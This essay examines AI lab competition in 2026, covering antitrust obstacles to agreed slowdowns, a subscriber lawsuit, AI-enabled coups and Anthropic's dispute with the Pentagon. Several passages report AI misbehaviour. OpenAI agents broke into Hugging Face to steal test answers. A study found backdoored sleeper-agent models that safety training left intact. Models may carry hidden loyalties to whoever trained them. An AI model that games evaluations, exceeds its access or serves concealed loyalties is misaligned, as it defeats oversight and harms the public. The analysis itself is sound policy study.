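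Anthropic's motive would be easier to judge if OpenAI or Google took a clear lead. If the new leader also refused to help people build frontier models, Anthropic's filter would look like what any company does to protect a lead. Fear of catastrophe would become the more likely explanation if the new leader left that work unrestricted.

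## Is an agreed slowdown a safety measure or a cartel?

A lab can refuse to help its rivals or slow its own research without anyone else's agreement. But if it slows down and its rivals don't, it may lose customers and staff while making the world very little safer. Labs that want to slow down therefore tend to want an agreement with their rivals. However, competition law is especially strict about agreements among leading companies to hold back their products.

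### Why a frightened lab might keep racing

Imagine two firms competing for total profits of $10 billion. Each can race or slow down. If they choose the same speed, they get $5 billion each. If only one races, it gets $9 billion and the other gets $1 billion. A disaster would wipe out all the profits, and its probability is 10 percent if both firms slow down, 30 percent if one races and 50 percent if both race. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

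| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm A slows down | 4.5, 4.5 | 0.7, 6.3 |
| Firm A races | 6.3, 0.7 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Firm A and Firm B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each expects $2.5 billion instead of the $4.5 billion it could have expected if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the idea to the labs.

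The table includes only the profit a firm would lose in a disaster. Let *L* be the additional loss a firm assigns to a disaster for other reasons, such as its founders' wish to stay alive. Racing adds $1.8 billion to a firm's expected profit and 20 percentage points to the risk of disaster, whatever the other firm does. The firm will therefore slow down without a pact once 0.2 × *L* exceeds $1.8 billion, or *L* exceeds $9 billion. This weakens the position of a lab that says it fears extinction but won't slow down until the others do.

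The lab's best reply is that its own restraint would hardly change the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent whenever at least one firm races. A firm facing a determined racer then gains no safety by slowing down, however large *L* is, and gives up $2 billion in expected profit. But if the other firm slows down, it wants to slow down too. Neither has a reason to cheat on a pact as long as it can see that the other is keeping it. (In Gan's model of the race, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing part of the way, which falls between these two cases.)

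Anthropic's stated position is close to the second case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company thought stopping alone would achieve little, as it also did when it dropped its promise to pause. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, agrees and notes that no lab paused after the 2023 moratorium letter.

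An agreed slowdown has much the same structure as a cartel. Two cement makers can both earn more if both produce less, but each is tempted to cheat. The difference is that a cement cartel makes builders pay more, while labs that hold back a dangerous model may make bystanders safer.

An agreed slowdown can be both a safety measure and a cartel. Suppose four labs each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If they all agree to halve their spending, each saves $10 billion a year and may lose no customers, because nobody else offers anything better. They would have that reason to sign even if AI were harmless.

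### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US competition law since 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so judges usually apply a "rule of reason" and weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits for competition. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, which means illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreeing to limit output is another.

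Felstead thinks a court might treat a formal pause as automatically illegal, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that judges ordinarily condemn output limits without further inquiry. The case is slightly more encouraging for the labs than that statement suggests, because the Court went on to weigh the effects of the NCAA's limits on televised college football. It did so because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. The NCAA still lost, and the labs would find it hard to argue that AI can't exist without agreements among competitors, since they have built many models without one.

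The labs might also lose if a court weighed the agreement's effects. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and a trade group couldn't argue otherwise in court. Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the labs. But the Court rejected the engineers' defense even though bad engineering can also hurt people who never hired the engineer.

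Judges have good historical reasons to be suspicious of an agreed slowdown. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies had presented their joint research as a way to solve the smog problem sooner, but the department said they had agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others were ready. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

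Officials can also misuse antitrust law. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the first Trump administration wanted. It closed the case a few months later without taking action. A lab's lawyers therefore have to consider how a hostile administration might treat a pact to slow down, as well as whether a fair judge would allow it.

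The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead considers a plan by AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after investigating and fixing the problem. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because the labs have no agreement, but the risk is high if they sign a contract to stop. Each lab could instead sign separately with the same auditor. That would be easier to defend than a contract among the labs, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

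The measures that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Losing would be expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their damages. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't.

### What can labs do without an exemption?

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both procedures often take months, which is too slow for urgent problems. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, AI could handle tasks nearly three times as long by the end of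 a six-month review. A favourable letter also wouldn't stop customers or states from suing.

General guidance would save each lab from asking separately. Felstead (2025) recounts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the two agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. The agencies have since asked for public comments on such collaboration, and several commenters asked them to protect joint safety work.

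Labs could also use standard-setting, in which an open body could write a common test for, say, whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens, and each lab could decide what to do about its own results. Companies have abused standard-setting too. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring argued that plastic pipe was a fire hazard, and they packed a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association with 230 new members who helped vote down a proposal to approve it. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel pipe makers had no immunity from antitrust law.

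Labs are also allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, when it let railways campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. If Congress required every lab to stop at a defined level of capability, labs wouldn't be conspiring by obeying. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

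### From a staff petition to a lawsuit

Pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, gained wide support inside the labs in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents tried to steal the answers to a test. A week later, more than 1,200 people at the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed it.

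*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes the appeal less of a staff revolt than it might sound.

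Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, just as badly aligned but more capable, might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

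He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying the weak models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic took the first, embedded evaluators, on its own. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that the second step might break competition law. He wanted the US government to mediate the talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,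 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But a waiver for conversations might not cover any limits the labs then agreed on.

Amodei also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In economic terms, this is the solution to a prisoner's dilemma, but a lawyer for the labs' customers could read his statement as a promise that the leading companies would stay in the lead.

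Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose lab is now called SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. He was probably right about common tests, but his approach would be legally riskier than Amodei's for an agreed limit on training.

The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why executives would want rules that would bankrupt them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful firms escape antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption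 (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Trump objected that the rules would ruin the companies, while Ferguson suspected that the companies would profit. Ferguson's objection is the more serious one, and it resembles the accusation of regulatory capture that Sacks had made in August.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They also cite the July petition, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Huamani reports that they object to a private agreement, but not to a lab slowing down by itself or to labs asking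 Congress for rules or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, used the fear of catastrophe against the labs, saying that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

The subscribers have a difficult case. Praising a competitor's essay isn't the same as promising to do what it proposes. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which is harder because Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.2 in the autumn.

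But public statements can lead to legal action against a company. In 2010 the FTC took action against U-Haul, a truck-rental company, partly because its chairman had used a call with investors to encourage a competitor to raise prices. The FTC didn't need to show that the competitor had accepted. Press coverage up to early December mentions no ruling in the AI case.

### The exemption in Congress

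Some members of Congress were already working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. In June Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, with Latta among the sponsors in the House.

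The bill's sponsors present it mainly as protection against Chinese copying. The one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes how foreign labs harvest answers from American models and contains almost nothing about slowing down. But the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has two parts. The first lets companies share information and help one another against listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those dangers.

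The bill has real safeguards. Companies would have to describe the danger and the planned limit to the Justice Department before they began. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the agreement served another purpose. An agreement that also saved each lab $10 billion might well fail that second test. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies couldn't prove both points, or if the agreement would probably make AI more dangerous overall.

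The second part is still very broad. Companies only have to give notice, so they could start the next day without anyone's approval. The notice would be secret, so a start-up or customer hurt by the pact might never learn the pact's terms. The bill says that the information-sharing part doesn't permit boycotts or dividing up a market, but it doesn't say this about agreed limits. Nor does it require those limits to apply to the companies' own models. Read literally, the bill might let a lab and a cloud company agree to refuse computing power to an open-weight developer they considered dangerous. A judge could well read it more narrowly, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the ambiguity.

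Latta's June version would have removed the exemption if the Justice Department or the FTC found that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill drops both that ground and the FTC's role. An agreement that did great damage to competition could therefore keep the exemption as long as its purpose was safety.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists supporters including the Future of Life Institute, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump. Google is the only frontier lab on the list. The release compares the bill to a 2015 law that lets companies warn one another about cyberattacks. That law is a good precedent for sharing information about threats but a poor one for limiting output, because warning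 a competitor about a hacker doesn't take any product off the market.

### Who would allow what?

Hardly anyone objects to sharing information about threats. Just Security says that fear of antitrust law has held back even a joint response to copying by foreign labs. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. Such a group could put outsiders at a disadvantage if its members learned about dangerous flaws months earlier. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting antitrust protection to exchanges that any qualified developer may join.

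Shared tests are nearly as easy to defend, because each lab still decides what to build. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Felstead still wants clearer protection, because company lawyers may advise against lawful cooperation if there is any chance of a lawsuit. In Lawfare in March, he suggested copying the exemption for cybersecurity.

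The serious disagreement is about limits on capability. Felstead would allow them through a narrow mechanism, with conditions to stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. The Schiff and Banks bill would allow them after notice. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), reject any antitrust exemption and call the request for one "a ruse", though they propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

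Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also opposed an exemption. Several say in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that existing law can distinguish real safety work from collusion, ideally with guidance or quick review letters from the agencies. One warns of a "long history" of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another would rather have the government regulate AI directly.

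One of these experts thinks it is dangerous even to ask judges to weigh safety against lost competition. Judges aren't trained to do it, and if safety can excuse a cartel, other industries will use their own good causes to excuse theirs. This seems right, and it is an argument for having Congress or a regulator decide how fast AI should advance. But if Congress refuses to decide and the danger is real, the argument doesn't help much, because existing law leaves the labs with tests, warnings and whatever each is willing to do alone.

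### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In October the Trump administration called the labs' request "moat-digging", business slang for building a lasting barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had described his waiver as narrow.

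A slowdown alone doesn't protect the leading labs from competition. If four of them agree to go slower and nobody else does, the others get a chance to catch up. Ordinary cartels have the same problem, because when members cut production, newcomers supply their customers. The agreement would protect the leaders only if its limits also applied to newcomers or if something else kept newcomers out, such as a licence requirement or a shortage of chips. So Ferguson was right to consider the requested rules and the requested exemption together.

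The kind of limit the labs choose also matters. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, a challenger's scores 80, and both companies normally gain 10 points a month. If they agree to go at half speed for six months, they end at 130 and 110, and the leader is still 20 points ahead. If they instead agree not to go above 110 for six months, the leader reaches that limit in one month and the challenger in three, so the leader gives up its whole lead.

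A ceiling is therefore much better evidence of concern for safety than an agreed speed, at least when the leader proposes it. In his August reply to Sacks, Amodei described something like a ceiling, which would hold back only the very best models while challengers caught up. The September essay discusses limits on the *rate* of progress, which could mean either. A ceiling has a safety drawback, since it would leave more labs close together at the frontier, and the models of AI races discussed earlier suggest that close races are usually more dangerous. A government that set the limit would have to choose between protecting the leader's advantage and encouraging a tighter race afterwards. The labs shouldn't make that choice, because each knows where it ranks.

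### Slowing down without a pact

There was still no exemption by the end of November, and Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay applies only to the main training run, and smaller-scale research continues. He said no particular incident had caused it. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

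*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a model to estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The estimate supports Anthropic's claim that one lab can't do much alone, but it also means that the delay made the world only very slightly safer.

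The delay may matter more as a signal. If each lab would slow down once it believed the others would too, one has to go first. Amodei says Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrate its belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. A signal has to involve some sacrifice to be convincing. Calling for a pact involves almost none, because the caller doesn't have to slow down unless its competitors do. Delaying alone gives OpenAI and Google six weeks to gain ground, so it is better evidence that the fear is sincere.

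It isn't very strong evidence, though. Six weeks is short, the research continues, and investors didn't seem to mind. Companies also postpone training runs for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished software, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic had such a reason, though its embedded evaluators might.

Anthropic's delay can't work as a cartel by itself, because customers can move to a competitor whenever they like and no competitor has to wait. If OpenAI now announced its own six-week delay, the subscribers' lawyers would probably cite it as proof of an agreement, even if OpenAI had acted only because it found Amodei's reasons convincing.

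Outsiders will learn more about Anthropic's motives when the six weeks end in January. If the other labs haven't slowed down and Anthropic extends the delay anyway, it will be making a growing sacrifice that is hard to explain as marketing. If it resumes training because nobody followed, outsiders will learn much less, since a sincere lab that thinks slowing down alone is useless would resume too, as would a lab that only wanted good publicity.

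## Could a safety-minded lab gain power that no one can check?

Competitors, customers, courts and officials can still constrain a lab, but some critics fear that this won't last. In the most serious version of the licence claim, a company convinced that only it can be trusted with AI builds a system so powerful that the company no longer needs anyone else's consent. A president or a general, who already commands an army, could use such a system in the same way.

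### How AI could help someone seize power

People who seize power have always needed many others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make such refusals matter much less. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. An armed drone ordered to fire on a crowd will do so unless someone has built it not to. This route mainly requires control of a state, because states have armies and police. But a lab's chief executive could do something similar inside the company by automating the work of engineers who might otherwise object or talk to a journalist.

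AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A model might pass every test and follow the law for years while secretly serving whoever trained it. A lab's leaders are the most obvious people to arrange this, though a rogue employee or a foreign spy might manage it too. They wouldn't need to hold public office. They could wait to use the loyalty until the armed forces had bought the model. If the model helped to train its successors, it might also pass the loyalty on to them.

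Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But responding to a year in the prompt is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which would have to work in situations the plotters hadn't foreseen.

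The last route is exclusive access to the best models, which either a lab or a government could have. If a lab had enough chips to run 500,000 copies of a model, each doing the work of a skilled analyst or hacker, its chief executive could quietly assign 1 percent of them to his own project. He would then have the equivalent of 5,000 skilled staff working only for him. A lab that carried out a pivotal act would be using its AI in roughly this way. Officials could gain the same advantage by taking over a lab's best model and keeping it from the courts and the opposition.

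A lab acting alone would still lack physical force. It could try to build drones, but that takes factories, which a government would probably notice. A lab could more plausibly gain power through a state, either by corrupting the systems the state relies on or by helping a leader stay in office illegally. Nobody has produced evidence that any frontier lab is planning this.

### An old fear among the founders

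For a decade, the people who run the labs have suspected one another of seeking unchecked power. In February 2016 Elon Musk wrote to his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The 2017 email about an "AGI dictatorship" came during negotiations over turning OpenAI into a business. Musk had asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message they told Sam Altman that they didn't fully trust his judgement either. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

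Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. In between, Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI, partly because they didn't trust its leaders to handle the technology well. Each time, people who feared that someone else would control AI started another company. This divided the power among more people, but none of the founders set up an outside body that could overrule them all.

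The emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, so the case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. A lawsuit can also be a slow check, since this trial came almost nine years after the emails.

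### What can a company promise?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI and by undemocratic countries with large data centres. In the next sentence, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he calls AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". He says they control the data centres, know best how to use the models, and may be in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to "brainwash".

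Amodei suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. According to Fortune, he told an interviewer the following month that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading these companies. If the leaders get there by chance, the public has little reason to assume they will be unusually trustworthy.

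Anthropic also asks its own AI model, Claude, to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published the same January, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also includes helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control of society in a short list of things that Claude must never do, however persuasive the argument.

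Anthropic tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. These are sensible questions, but someone plotting a coup wouldn't describe the whole plan. He might ask one copy of Claude to summarise army officers' debts and another to reschedule guard duty at a television station, and neither request would look like part of a coup.

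A bigger weakness is that Anthropic can retrain Claude. Anthropic tells Claude to stop helping if the company's own official processes become involved in extreme misconduct, but even then not to resist retraining or shutdown. This is sensible, because a model that fought its developer whenever it judged the developer wicked might be wrong, and nobody could correct it. But it means that the company's leaders could retrain a Claude that refused them. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline models, and the company trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

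The promise still offers some protection. Whoever controls the company's board and votes could order staff to remove the rule, but some employees would probably object, resign or tell the press. The rule also gives employees and outsiders a public standard to point to. This protection will weaken as AI takes over the work of training new models, because fewer people will have to take part. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outsiders check models for secret loyalties and that several independent groups get access to the most powerful systems. A company can invite such checks, but if it can also end them whenever it likes, they constrain it only for as long as it allows them.

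### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic came into conflict with the Department of Defense, which has far more power than any lab. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

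Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would carry out attacks without a human making the decisions. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

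Amodei defended the limit on weapons on practical grounds, saying that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could study the movements of millions of people one by one, which human analysts could never have done.

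On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. As Lin observed, these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

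Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth's ban, taken literally, could have crippled Anthropic, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are military contractors. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

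Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
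|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, although Michael's memo had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.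 Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but couldn't impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority of the appeals court in Washington, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the broader law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

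Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority has turned a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same problem. Any company that replaces Anthropic must now accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

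Lin's account of the motive behind the February announcements seems more convincing. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) points out that punishing a company for refusing to participate isn't automatically punishing it for speech. But it treats remarks such as Hegseth's about "sanctimonious rhetoric" as close to an admission that the government was punishing speech. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The appeals court's account fits the narrower decision to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems, since a department might well drop a product whose limits it can't accept, whatever the seller says in public.

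On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The judges hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse expects them to grant the request because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

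### A veto or a refusal?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. There is a serious argument behind the accusation. Americans elect the government, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war. If a few companies supply AI that the armed forces need and each adds its own limits, those limits start to work like laws that no legislature passed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court's majority raised the possibility that constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

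Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is right, officers under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operations.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which the press identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A company may ask such questions only to learn how people use its product, but they would understandably alarm a military customer.

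On a more favourable reading, Anthropic acted like the Soviet commanders who refused to attack the parliament. Its refusal was milder than theirs, because it only declined to supply a service and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. A government that can buy the same service elsewhere still makes its own decisions, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban.

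That deal is good evidence that Anthropic had no veto, but it also shows how weak a private check is. One company's refusal protects Americans from surveillance only if every other capable company also refuses, or if switching companies takes long enough for Congress to act.

A lab's refusal could become a real veto if the lab got so far ahead that the government couldn't get the same thing elsewhere. On 17 April, about six weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model around then. If Anthropic had that kind of lead, it might have good reasons for refusing the government, but the decision would be Anthropic's.

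In 2026 Anthropic stayed within what a lab may reasonably decide alone. It refused two military uses of Claude but permitted many others, argued its case in public and went to court. The government could have responded proportionately by buying from another supplier. Instead it threatened Anthropic's business with unrelated customers, which was more authoritarian than Anthropic's conduct. Still, neither Amodei nor Hegseth should make the final decision on mass surveillance. Congress could pass a law limiting both disputed uses, which would bind every supplier and every later administration.

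The appeals court's point about training deserves more attention than it got in the dispute. The Pentagon can't verify everything a developer has trained a model to do, which is what makes secret loyalties dangerous. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so excluding the one company that stated its limits openly does not protect against a developer that hides them.

### Government control or wide distribution

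A government could take control of the most powerful AI. Security vetting might make it harder for a lab's staff to plant a secret loyalty, and voters could remove the politicians in charge. But those politicians would control the best models, the army and the police, so they would be best placed to replace everyone who might disobey. They could also watch the opposition closely enough that they would be unlikely to lose an election. Caplan's fear of lasting totalitarianism is mainly about this kind of power.

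A promise to use AI only lawfully gives limited protection, because governments interpret the law for themselves. After the September 2001 attacks, lawyers at the US Justice Department secretly approved a programme that collected Americans' communications without warrants. In 2004 their successors concluded that parts of it lacked an adequate legal basis. The public learned of the programme only in late 2005, when a newspaper reported it after officials agreed to talk. If software had been doing those officials' jobs, the programme might have stayed secret much longer.

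Releasing models widely, as open-weight developers propose, makes exclusive access much harder to keep. Outside researchers could also examine a published model for hidden behaviour, though they might not find it. But wide release makes other abuses easier. A small group could use an open model to attack a hospital's computers or perhaps to make a pathogen, and a dictator's police could use it for surveillance without any company's permission. Wide release also spreads power less evenly than it seems to, since only someone with enormous data centres could run 500,000 copies of a model.

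Leaving AI with a few private labs makes secret loyalties, propaganda and private bargains with politicians easier. But the labs can compete with one another, and a government can fine them or close them down. A close alliance between a leading lab and a government would probably be most dangerous, because the lab could supply obedient systems and the government can already use force. Most of the people who could expose such an alliance would work for the lab or the government.

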